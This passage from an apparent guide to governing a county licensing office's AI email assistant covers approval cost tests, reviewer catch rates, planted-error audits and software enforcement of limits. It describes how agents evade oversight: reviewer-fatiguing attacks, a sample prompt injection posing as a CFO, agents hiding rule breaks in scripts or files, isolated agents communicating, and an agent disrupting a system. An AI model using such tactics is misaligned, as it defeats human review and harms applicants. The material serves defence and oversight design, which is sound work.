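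The Forum accepts that a checkpoint may be a coded rule instead of a person, especially at high volume. A rule can check that a reply is going to the address on record more reliably than a tired clerk can. But it can't check whether the reply answers the question, and it doesn't count as approval where the law requires a person to decide.

Both frameworks help an office find the places where it may need approval. They leave it to choose the numbers.

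### A test of whether approval is worth its cost

For ordinary, correctable mistakes, an office can compare what approval saves with what it costs. It needs four figures:

- *p*, the share of the agent's actions that are wrong
- *d*, the share of those errors that a reviewer catches
- *L*, the average loss from an error that nobody catches
- *c*, the cost of one review.

Out of *N* actions, *p* × *N* are wrong. Reviewers catch a share *d* of these and save *L* each time, for a total saving of *p* × *d* × *L* × *N*. Reviewing all the actions costs *c* × *N*. Dividing both totals by *N* shows that requiring approval is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

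The figures below are illustrative. A clerk's time costs $45 an hour, so a two-minute check of a reply costs $1.50 and a one-minute check of a routing costs $0.75. A wrong reply costs the applicant and the office a combined $150 on average. A wrong routing costs only $10, because the officer who receives the case sends it back.

| Action | *p* | *d* | *L* | Value of a review | Cost of a review | Result |
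|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reply | 2% | 70% | $150 | $2.10 | $1.50 | Require approval |
| Route a case | 3% | 70% | $10 | $0.21 | $0.75 | Allow |

If the assistant answered all 2,400 emails in the pilot, about 48 replies would be wrong. Clerks reviewing the replies would catch about 34 of these errors, which would save $5,040 and cost $3,600 in clerks' time. Reviewing 2,400 routings would save $504 and cost $1,800.

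Routing has the higher error rate but needs approval less, because its mistakes do less harm. The case for requiring approval of replies is weaker than it looks, since approval would merely break even if the error rate fell to about 1.4%, or if clerks caught half the errors instead of 70%. An office usually knows least about the catch rate, so it should try several values for that rate before relying on the result.

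An unnecessary approval takes time and can also weaken the review of other actions. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints can become routine, with reviewers deferring to the agent. Suppose the county made clerks approve routings as well, and the extra hour a day reduced the share of wrong replies they caught from 70% to 60%. The office would lose $0.30 in protection on each reply and gain $0.21 on each routing, before paying for the extra hour.

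The test compares approval with no approval, so it doesn't show whether the assistant should do the work at all. If clerks caught only 40% of errors, reviewing a reply would be worth $1.20 and would fail the test, yet unreviewed replies would still cause an average of $3 of harm each. The office should then improve the review or go back to having clerks write the replies, rather than let the assistant send them without review.

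### Where the test must not be used

An office shouldn't use this calculation for decisions that affect people's rights. It adds up losses across everyone, so saving the office a little on each of thousands of cases can outweigh a wrongful refusal that ruins one person's business.

It also does not work for irreversible harm, because *L* stands for the cost of repairing the harm. If a reply gives someone's home address to their violent former partner, no amount of money can undo that, so any figure the office enters for *L* will be arbitrary.

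The test also fails for rare catastrophes, because their rate is too uncertain. Suppose an action could cause a $5 million loss and reviewers would catch 70% of such errors. A review is worth $35 if the error happens once in 100,000 actions, but only $0.35 if it happens once in 10 million. Whether to require approval depends on which rate is right, and a pilot of 2,400 emails is too small to show that. An attacker can also make the error far more common than it was in past records.

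For all three, the arithmetic does not override the answers to the five questions. Those answers already require approval for any message that leaves the office, so the county's clerks would still have to approve replies even if the test had favoured sending them without approval. The test is most useful for actions that pass all five questions, when the office is deciding whether to require approval anyway.

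### When evidence can loosen a threshold

After a week or two without problems, someone will suggest dropping an approval. In the county, the most likely candidate is the approval for general answers drawn from the published rules, because these answers reveal nothing about the applicant and staff can usually correct a mistake with a second email. Before dropping it, the office would have to amend its rule that a person approves every outgoing message and find out how often the assistant is wrong.

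Suppose that clerks check 300 replies of this kind in the first week and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the office can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut gives the same answer by putting the upper limit at about 3 divided by *n* after *n* cases with no errors. At an error rate of 1%, approval is worth 0.01 × 0.7 × $150, or $1.05 a reply. That is less than the $1.50 it costs, so approval seems unnecessary.

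But the clerks may have missed some errors. If they catch only 70%, the 1% limit applies only to the errors they catch, so the limit on all errors is 1% divided by 0.7, or about 1.4%. At that limit, approval is again worth the $1.50 it costs.

Another clean week would halve the upper limit on the error rate, but that limit would still depend on the assumption that clerks catch 70% of errors, which is a guess. Clerks who approve everything unread also report no errors. If clerks catch only 10%, then 300 clean approvals are consistent with an error rate of 10%, or six wrong replies a day in an inbox of 60. The agency can't tell from the approval records whether the assistant is accurate or the clerks have stopped checking.

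Loosening a threshold therefore needs an independent audit. Someone who took no part in the approvals should compare a random sample of the assistant's drafts with the published rules and the case files, without knowing what the clerks decided. The auditor has to see the original drafts, since a clerk may have corrected a mistake before sending the reply. Checking 300 drafts at five minutes each would take 25 hours.

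If a careful auditor finds no errors in 300 drafts, the 1% limit and the case for dropping approval both hold. A single error would raise the limit to about 1.6% and the value of approval to about $1.65, so approval would stay. The result applies only to the assistant as it was during the audit. A new model, new instructions or a change in the renewal rules would restart the count.

Before launch, the office writes down what evidence would justify giving the agent more authority. It then needs that evidence, new approvals and an updated record before expanding that authority, a requirement the World Economic Forum calls a promotion gate. Setting the standard in advance stops a team from settling for whatever number the pilot produces. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend continuous evaluation both to widen an agent's scope and to reduce it after failures. Reducing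 scope requires less evidence than widening it, since one serious mistake can justify restoring an approval requirement the same day.

### The county's thresholds

The county adds these rules to its boundary document. The numbers are starting points, which it can tighten at any time.

- The assistant may route up to 20 cases an hour and 100 in any 24 hours. A clerk confirms any further routing.
- A clerk also confirms a routing if the sender matches no record or more than one, if the assistant has already routed the case twice, or if it reports that it is unsure. A high confidence score never removes an approval.
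- Replies and refund proposals still need the approvals in the action table, however small the refund. The finance officer sees the running total for the licence and for the week. The supervisor must also approve a second proposal for the same licence, or any proposal that takes the week's total above $1,000.
- The supervisor may add an approval immediately. Removing one requires an independent audit of at least 300 randomly chosen drafts with no errors, a fresh look at the five questions, and the signature of the official who approved the boundary document.

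## Making human approval catch errors

The county relies on its clerks to catch wrong replies, but the 70% catch rate in its cost test was a guess. In three recent studies of people supervising AI agents, reviewers caught between 14% and 60% of the actions they should have stopped. An office therefore has to design its review carefully and measure whether it works.

### What reviewers have caught

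*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. All were based on the assumption that people can recognise and correct a machine's mistakes, but Green found that most research contradicts this. London police officers showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, when they judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding release recommendations based on risk scores, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

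That evidence mostly concerns scores and predictions, and approving an agent's actions is a different job. The largest test of such approvals comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission before running most commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

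Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers also had little at stake, because they weren't working on their own projects. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, since the stakes were equally low throughout.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the visible checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that those checks covered only the basics. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in the programming language helped, with success rates of 17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

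*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the best result, from 34 people outside the software industry. Each person approved or refused 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of those. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

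| Study | Reviewers | What they had to stop | How often it came up | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | A clearly dangerous command | Once a session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew some Python | Faulty code that passed the visible checks | One task in three | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | Actions beyond the assigned task | 7 actions in 18 | 59.6% |

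Reviewers did better where problems were more common, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers read computer commands. Some of the "overreach" in Yan's study was also a matter of personal preference. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

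Studies of advice are less discouraging. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence and was attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. Neither experiment found automation bias. In the second, however, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. *Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested Dutch police officers on a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition.

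The most likely explanation for the conflict is that people in the advice studies had evidence or a view of their own to compare with the machine's suggestion, while someone clicking through routine requests often has neither. A renewal clerk could be in either position, because she knows the rules better than most of these participants knew their tasks but will see 60 similar drafts a day, nearly all correct. None of the studies tested officials approving letters, so the county can't use their results to estimate what share of errors its clerks will catch.

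### What weakens an approval

Human approval fails most obviously when reviewers get too many requests. People can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make a system less safe.

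An attacker can exploit this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, someone could send the county 40 dull questions before the harmful one.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes, in its review of earlier research, that time pressure makes people rely more on the machine. Rare errors are also a problem, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong for hours has little reason to keep looking. If 2% of the county's drafts are wrong, a clerk will see about one wrong draft a day. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven cases are very few, but the result suggests that a visible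 failure may keep people alert only briefly.

Reviewers also need enough context to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the approval request was uninformative in 31 of the file incidents, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. The same problem can occur in plain English, as when a clerk who can't see the fee on the record approves "Your renewal fee is $85" without knowing whether the amount is right.

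Reviewers' sense of responsibility can also affect how carefully they check. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that people may follow a computer's advice to limit their own responsibility, while *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly. Both can be true, because accountability probably helps when the reviewer has the power and time to act on what she finds. A clerk who gets complaints about every delay, but can't slow the queue or have the assistant corrected, is safest approving whatever the assistant proposes.

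Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied oversight of agents in a computational biology laboratory. The Social Science Research Council summarises their four requirements as knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of its actions, having real control over it, and intervening in time when it fails. An approval button gives a reviewer only part of that control and meets none of the other three requirements.

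### The daily load

The county expects 60 replies and about five refund proposals a day. At two minutes a reply and six minutes a refund, review takes two hours of the clerks' time and half an hour of the finance officer's each day. The office has to free them from other duties for that time, because nobody can review properly between phone calls.

Suppose volume doubles before a renewal deadline and staffing doesn't.

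| | Planned day | Double volume, same hours | Double volume, same care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Minutes per reply | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Refund proposals | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Minutes per refund | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Staff hours | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The middle column shows what happens if nobody decides anything. The clerks clear the queue every day, but each applicant gets half the checking. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference must be the time it took to fix the fault, so the figures don't show that participants would have caught the rest with five more minutes. But a clerk who has one minute to read the email, the record and the reply will skip something.

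A daily cap prevents that. The county allows 60 reply approvals and five refund approvals a day, and anything above that waits until the next day, with licences closest to expiry first. The cap doesn't add staff time, so if volume stays doubled for a working week, 300 replies will be waiting by the end of it, which is ten hours of review. But a manager can see that backlog and has to staff it, whereas less careful reviewing would go unnoticed.

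But an office shouldn't assume that a smaller queue guarantees better checking. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people first wrote standing rules for what the agent could do, and saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18. When a request for an overreaching action reached them, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who reviewed everything. The cause is unclear because the groups differed in more than the number of requests, but the rules may have made people feel safer.

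When no reviewer is free, the work waits, and a reply must never be sent automatically because time ran out. The Government of Canada wants departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it and how to manage reviewer fatigue. It also recommends naming a delegate for the person accountable for an agent. The county needs delegates for its approvers too, especially the finance officer, since a week's holiday would otherwise hold up every refund.

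### What the clerk sees and can do

The approval screen should show the complete reply and the address it will go to, next to the applicant's email, the three fields from the licence record and the published rule the reply relies on. For a refund, the finance officer needs the amount, the fee on record and the payment history. The office's software then has to send exactly what the person approved.

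Better presentation has limits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when shown the usual long display of steps and summaries. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but the paper found no gain in accuracy.

The office should show the clerk sources rather than the assistant's explanations. Selten and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on police officers' trust in AI recommendations. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust even wrong recommendations more. The assistant didn't write the licence record, so the clerk can use it to catch mistakes in the draft.

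Ordinary software can compare the date and fee in a draft with the record and hold back any draft that doesn't match, which leaves the clerk more time for the rest. Anthropic's automated check, itself an AI model, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had let through. A classifier can learn to recognise clearly dangerous commands like these, but not a reply that misreads an applicant's question. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

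Refusing a draft should take no more effort than approving it. If approval takes one click but refusal means writing a justification and then the reply from scratch, a busy clerk will find reasons to approve. The county's screen has equally sized send, edit and refuse buttons, with none selected in advance. A refused draft goes to whichever clerk is on correspondence duty, and giving a reason is optional. This design rests more on common sense than on experiments. Yan's participants had equally easy "allow" and "deny" choices and still let 40% of the overreach through.

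A clerk also needs a way to report a repeated error. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from ruling out an entire approach. If the assistant keeps drafting replies that tell people to renew by post when the rules allow online renewal, refusing each draft wastes the clerk's time. She should be able to flag the advice once, so that the supervisor can correct the assistant's instructions.

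### Judging first, and taking turns

A draft can settle the clerk's view too early, so the county can have her judge a small sample of cases before seeing the draft. For these cases, the screen shows the email and the record but hides the draft until she has noted her answer in one line. Three cases a day at an extra three minutes each would add nine minutes to her day.

Green, who is sceptical of human oversight in general, accepts that this technique can improve how people work with algorithms. Evidence also supports withholding advice some of the time. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants first made their own risk assessments. Those who then saw the algorithm's advice only at selected times responded to it more than those who always saw it. The second group learned to imitate the algorithm in their first judgments, and would presumably pick up its mistakes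 as well.

A clerk who judges first may reject a correct draft because she has already committed herself to a different answer. The Dutch police officers followed advice that agreed with their own judgment. When the clerk's note and the draft disagree, she should go back to the record and the rule to settle the question.

The sample also keeps clerks in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems weakens the skills that oversight needs. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The county's clerks probably won't forget how to answer a renewal email in eight weeks, but if the assistant goes into regular use, a clerk hired afterwards may never learn. Canada suggests that experts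 occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand, so that the office can compare the results and see if the agent or the staff need retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, but their position paper doesn't test either idea. The decline after 50 requests in Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to break up the work, although it may not carry over, since a letter takes two minutes to review and a command took two seconds. The county splits its 60 replies into four half-hour batches of 15, and two clerks alternate. Both have to know the renewal rules well, because the gap between beginners and advanced programmers in the other study suggests that a fresh reviewer who doesn't know the subject would be worse than a tired one who does.

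### Planted errors

An approval rate doesn't show how many errors clerks miss. Suppose two offices each review 60 drafts a day and approve 98% of them. In the first, 2% of drafts are wrong and the clerks catch them all, so no wrong replies go out. In the second, 20% are wrong and the clerks catch one in ten, so about 11 wrong replies go out each day.

*Let the Agent Do It?* likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Anthropic's figures on its users are ambiguous in the same way. Users refuse only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do not approve everything. But most commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan because they want to change it.

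To tell the two offices apart, someone has to know in advance which drafts are wrong, so the supervisor puts drafts with deliberate mistakes into the queue and counts how many the clerks stop. The clerks would stop nearly all of them in the first office and about a tenth in the second.

Two planted errors a day would take four minutes of clerks' time daily and add up to 80 over the pilot. If clerks caught 56 of the 80, the catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 59% to 80%. After two weeks, 14 out of 20 would also be 70%, but the range would be about 46% to 88%. The office shouldn't draw firm conclusions from the early results unless they are very poor.

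The agency can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors got through. Suppose clerks refuse 34 wrong drafts during the pilot. If they catch 70% of errors, there were about 49 wrong drafts in total and 15 went out. If they catch 14%, there were about 243, and 209 applicants received a wrong answer.

Planting mistakes works only if they resemble real ones. The county could plant last year's fee, an expiry date that is off by a month, a reply that fails to mention a missing document, and an accurate answer to a question the applicant didn't ask. The independent audit of drafts will provide more examples. The supervisor should also vary the applicants' names, given the finding that people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype.

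The office has to count false alarms too, because a clerk who refused everything would catch every planted error. A pilot described by AI Village compares ways of asking people to approve an agent's actions, and records how often they catch planted misbehaviour and how often they flag clean requests. In one method, the reviewer predicts what an action will do before approving it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a longer list of measures, including the time and mental effort review takes and whether the reviewer's intervention fixed the problem.

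No planted error may reach a real person, so the county uses invented applicants, and its software blocks replies to them even if a clerk approves them. The supervisor tells the clerks beforehand that the test exists, and doesn't use individual scores for discipline. A clerk who feared for her job would start rejecting good drafts, and the results would no longer reflect how clerks normally review them.

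Planted errors may also keep people alert, but this is less certain. Participants in the programming study caught 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. But they also had more practice by then, and their alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade within a task or two. Telling a clerk immediately that she missed a planted error takes no extra work and may help. Two planted errors a day are probably too few to keep anyone alert across 60 replies.

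### The county's review rules

The county adds these to its boundary document.

- Two trained clerks alternate in batches of 15 replies. The daily cap is 60 replies and five refund proposals, and the rest wait.
- The supervisor stands in for an absent clerk, and a named deputy for the finance officer.
- On three replies a day, the clerk notes her own answer before the draft appears.
- The supervisor plants two errors a day and reviews catches and false alarms every fortnight. If clerks have caught fewer than half after 20 planted errors, the cap drops to 30 replies a day, with four minutes for each. If the next 20 go no better, clerks go back to writing the replies themselves.

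### Whether approval makes a poor system look safe

Green's deeper objection is that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows the requirement. It reassures officials and the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The companies behind the software also blamed its users. Green concludes that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

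Some reviewers do catch errors, however. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. The county's procedures called for a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, so overriding the tool took some effort. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* argues that whether people trust a system too much or too little depends on the type of task and the level of automation. If so, poor results from facial recognition or bail hearings don't establish how reviewers will perform in a licensing office.

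Green argues that overseers face an impossible job because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than people do, then ask those people to check the predictions. The licensing office is better placed because its clerks can look up facts such as an expiry date, rather than having to judge a prediction such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Review has a much better chance of catching errors when the reviewer can look up the right answer, and the county's denied list keeps the assistant away from most decisions where that isn't possible.

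The objection about blame still applies even if the clerks do well. When a wrong reply goes out, the log will show which clerk approved it, but not which manager gave her one minute to read it. The county can correct for this by recording the queue length and the time available with each approval, and by holding the official who signed the boundary document accountable for the overall error rate.

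Green would go further and require an agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm, along with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before adopting it. No county has that evidence before its pilot, because it comes from the errors planted during the pilot. Afterwards, the county could publish the catch rate and present it to the county board before the board votes on regular use.

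## Enforcing the limits in software

So far the county's lists, thresholds and review rules exist only on paper. Ordinary software outside the model has to check every action against them before the action runs, because putting the rules in the assistant's instructions doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. The office should still paste them into the instructions, since that is the quickest way to apply them and the assistant will then propose fewer actions it can't take.

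### Why an instruction is not a boundary

A model may misread a rule. If the county's assistant is told never to cancel a licence, it might still set one to "inactive" because the owner has retired, which has the same effect. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the reasons an agent may act unexpectedly. A model may also lose a rule during a long task, because the software around it often condenses earlier text to make room, and the summary can omit a rule given at the start. Someone may also get the model to ignore the rule, by prompt injection or simply by claiming to be in charge.

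The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on these problems on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. It recommends repeating critical instructions during long tasks, but adds "do not rely on prompting alone", Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It also warns against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC plans to replace the advice with formal guidance. ICAEW, a British accountancy institute, notes that the advice is meant for public bodies as well as companies.

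In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how often models break an explicit rule about tools. Each of 200 tasks tempted an agent to use a tool outside its area. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay an urgent $5,000 refund. Without guidance, three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt named every permitted tool and forbade all others, the rates fell to 4%, 11.5% and 37%.

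These rates won't carry over to the county, because two of the models were small, all the tasks were adversarial, and the test forced the model to pick a tool each time. Newer models would probably do better. The spread between 4% and 37% is more informative, because Uppala found that a model's general ability didn't predict how well it would follow the list.

In a third version of the test, software removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, and the rate fell to zero for all three models. Any design that hides the tools would produce that result. The software also checks each tool call, in case the model names a tool that wasn't on its list.

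### One reply from proposal to sending

Suppose an applicant asks the county whether anything is missing from a renewal, and the assistant drafts an answer from the record.

1. The model produces a request to use the "send reply" tool, with the case number, recipient and text. Nothing has gone out yet.
2. A separate program, the checker, intercepts the request. It looks up whose email started the case, which tool the assistant wants, the values in the request, what kind of data the assistant has already opened, and how many similar actions it has taken.
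3. The checker compares these facts with the office's policy and allows the request, holds it for approval or refuses it. It holds this one, because a clerk must approve every reply.
4. The clerk reads the reply and approves it. The checker confirms that nothing has changed since the clerk saw it.
5. The checker sends the reply under the assistant's own identity, using a credential that expires within minutes and permits nothing except sending mail.
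6. The checker, not the assistant, records the event in a log that the assistant can't alter.

Security specialists call such a checker a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a system of this kind for AI agents, defines it as a trusted component that agents can't bypass and that stops any action against the policy. The county's checker contains no language model, so persuasive wording can't change its decisions. It can still apply a bad rule or act on wrong information about a record.

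The running totals in step 2 matter because identical requests can require different answers. The county's assistant is allowed to route 20 cases an hour, so the 21st request exceeds the limit even if it looks just like the first. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) therefore defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes next and the state of the organisation. A filter that checks only the proposed action can't apply the county's routing limit, or its rule that replies must go to the address on any record the assistant has opened.

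The part of the county's policy that covers routing, replies and cancellations could look like this.

```
for each call the assistant proposes:

  if the tool is cancel_licence:
      refuse

  if the tool is route_case:
      if the queue closes cases automatically:
          refuse
      if routings in the past hour >= 20
      or routings in the past 24 hours >= 100
      or records matching the sender is not 1
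      or earlier routings of this case >= 2
      or the assistant reports that it is unsure:
          hold for a clerk
      otherwise:
          allow

  if the tool is send_reply:
      if a record is open and the recipient
      is not the address on that record:
          refuse
      if no record is open and the recipient
      is not the sender:
          refuse
      otherwise:
          hold for a clerk

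  for any other tool:
      refuse

when a clerk approves a held call:
  if the call differs from the one the clerk saw
  or the approval is more than an hour old
  or a rule above now refuses the call:
      refuse
  otherwise:
      run it once
```

The last rule for tools is to deny by default, so the full policy also needs entries for reading email, looking up records, drafting and proposing refunds. That rule would block cancellations even without the first entry. The first entry prevents someone from accidentally allowing cancellations by later adding a general permission to change records.

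The checker has to keep the counts itself, since a model that reports its own totals could get them wrong or follow a hidden instruction to misstate them.

It should also give the assistant a reason for each refusal. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an enforcement system for programming agents with and without explanations. After the system detected a violation, the agent went on to comply 97.7% of the time when it received an explanation and 31.4% of the time when it received only a generic error. In the county, the message "recipient is not the address on the record" lets the assistant correct the address, whereas "error" may lead it to try the same thing another way.

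### The assistant's identity and credentials

A credential, such as a password, key or temporary token, proves to another system that a program may use that system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal credentials more easily when an organisation shares them between agents or never changes them. They recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, and fresh proof of identity before every privileged action.

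Oklahoma requires much of this. Its agencies may not run agents through shared accounts, and an agent may not keep standing access to sensitive systems without specific approval. Where technically feasible, agents must get access for one task at a time. The "must" criteria in the Australian Government addendum on agents include a unique identity for each agent and controls that prevent an agent from assigning itself access.

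Never giving the assistant the credential is safer still. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests using a proxy, an intermediary program that adds the credential to each outgoing request. The county's checker can do this. A hidden instruction then can't make the assistant reveal the credential, and the assistant can reach the case system only through the checker.

The case-system administrator should also remove the account's permission to change a licence's status. The case system would then block a cancellation even if a fault in the checker let it through. Some case systems group permissions in bundles that an administrator can't split. If so, the checker is the only protection, and the office should test it thoroughly enough to rely on it alone.

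A disputed incident at Amazon shows how easily people can overlook such permissions. According to ICAEW, a newspaper reported that in December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business let an AI agent try to fix a problem, and that the agent disrupted a cost-reporting system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that any tool or manual action could have caused the same disruption. Even if Amazon is right, an agent with a narrower role couldn't have caused it.

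### Permissions checked only once

Many systems check permissions when a program starts and then reuse the stored result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and fetches account information from other systems. The organisation using the agent adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use account-management functions that should need a new check each time, because the agent still relies on the stored permissions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

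Stored permissions can cause problems even without an attacker. Suppose the county's supervisor notices at eleven o'clock that the assistant is misrouting cases and withdraws its permission to route. If the software last checked permissions at eight, the assistant will keep routing cases until someone restarts it. The six agencies recommend one central point that decides on each request as it arrives.

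Checking each action in software adds negligible delay. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a checker called FORGE that took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision with 32 agents running at once. A language model usually takes seconds to produce its next request.

### An action that changes after approval

A clerk approves a reply, but the software has the model rewrite it before sending it. The new text gives a different deadline. The log shows an approval, even though the clerk never saw the letter that was sent.

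The office can prevent this by attaching the approval to the exact action. When the clerk clicks "approve", the software computes a short code, called a hash, from the recipient, the text and the case number. Changing one character produces a different code. Just before sending, the checker computes the code again and blocks the reply if the codes differ. The joint guidance also recommends cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, which prove who approved them. Each approval should work only once, or a program that retries after a network fault could send the reply twice.

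An approved message can become wrong even if its text stays the same. If the clerk approves "Your renewal fee is $85" at five o'clock and the fee rises overnight, the code will still match in the morning, so the county's approvals expire after an hour.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a looser form of binding on a group of agents that search US drug labels for side effects. Each agent was supposed to get a supervisor's approval before querying the database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials, and no trial complied fully. With FORGE, which accepted an approval only for the session that had requested it, no query got through without approval. The agents reached the right answer in all 15 trials either way, but FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds. Approving a whole session is reasonable for reading public drug labels, but with letters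 to applicants, it would let a clerk approve one reply and release several.

### Tools that hide many actions

A checker can only evaluate what a request contains. If the county gives the assistant a tool called "update case", both routing a case and cancelling a licence may arrive as a request to update a field. The checker then has to inspect the field and its new value, and whoever writes the policy has to know every field that matters. A tool that runs any database query or program is even harder to check, because one request can contain many actions.

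Zheng and colleagues measured the problem with rules from real software projects, such as running the tests before saving a change. They had an AI agent generate 190 sequences of actions, of which 114 broke a rule. Some did so openly, some through a script the agent had written earlier, and some through a file that looked harmless. Three systems that examined only the agent's tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, and almost none of those hidden in files. ActPlane, which monitors what programs do on the computer, detected 77%. It wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 sequences that broke no rule, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three systems.

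ActPlane monitors one computer's operating system, so it missed some changes that agents made inside another service, such as a database. The county keeps its licence records in such a service, so ActPlane could miss changes to them. The better remedy is to replace "update case" with a tool that can only move a case between named queues. A programmer can write this tool in a day or so, and the checker's rule for it will be short enough for an official to read.

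An agent that operates a screen is the extreme case, since its requests are clicks and keystrokes. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) state in *Progent* that their enforcement system doesn't cover such agents, and suggest that future policies might confine clicks to one region of the screen. Until that works, the only firm limit is what the agent's login can do in each application. An auditor would also have to work out from a list of clicks which letter the agent sent. The county shouldn't use a screen-operating agent in its pilot, even if its case system offers no other connection. A clerk can do the routing instead.

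The environment the assistant runs in also needs limits. The NCSC advises denying network access by default and listing the permitted connections, which for the county would be the case system, the mail server and the model supplier. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents in a company's evaluation had communicated with one another, so an office should test its assistant's isolation. A technician can start by trying to reach an outside website and another department's files from the assistant's environment.

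### The log

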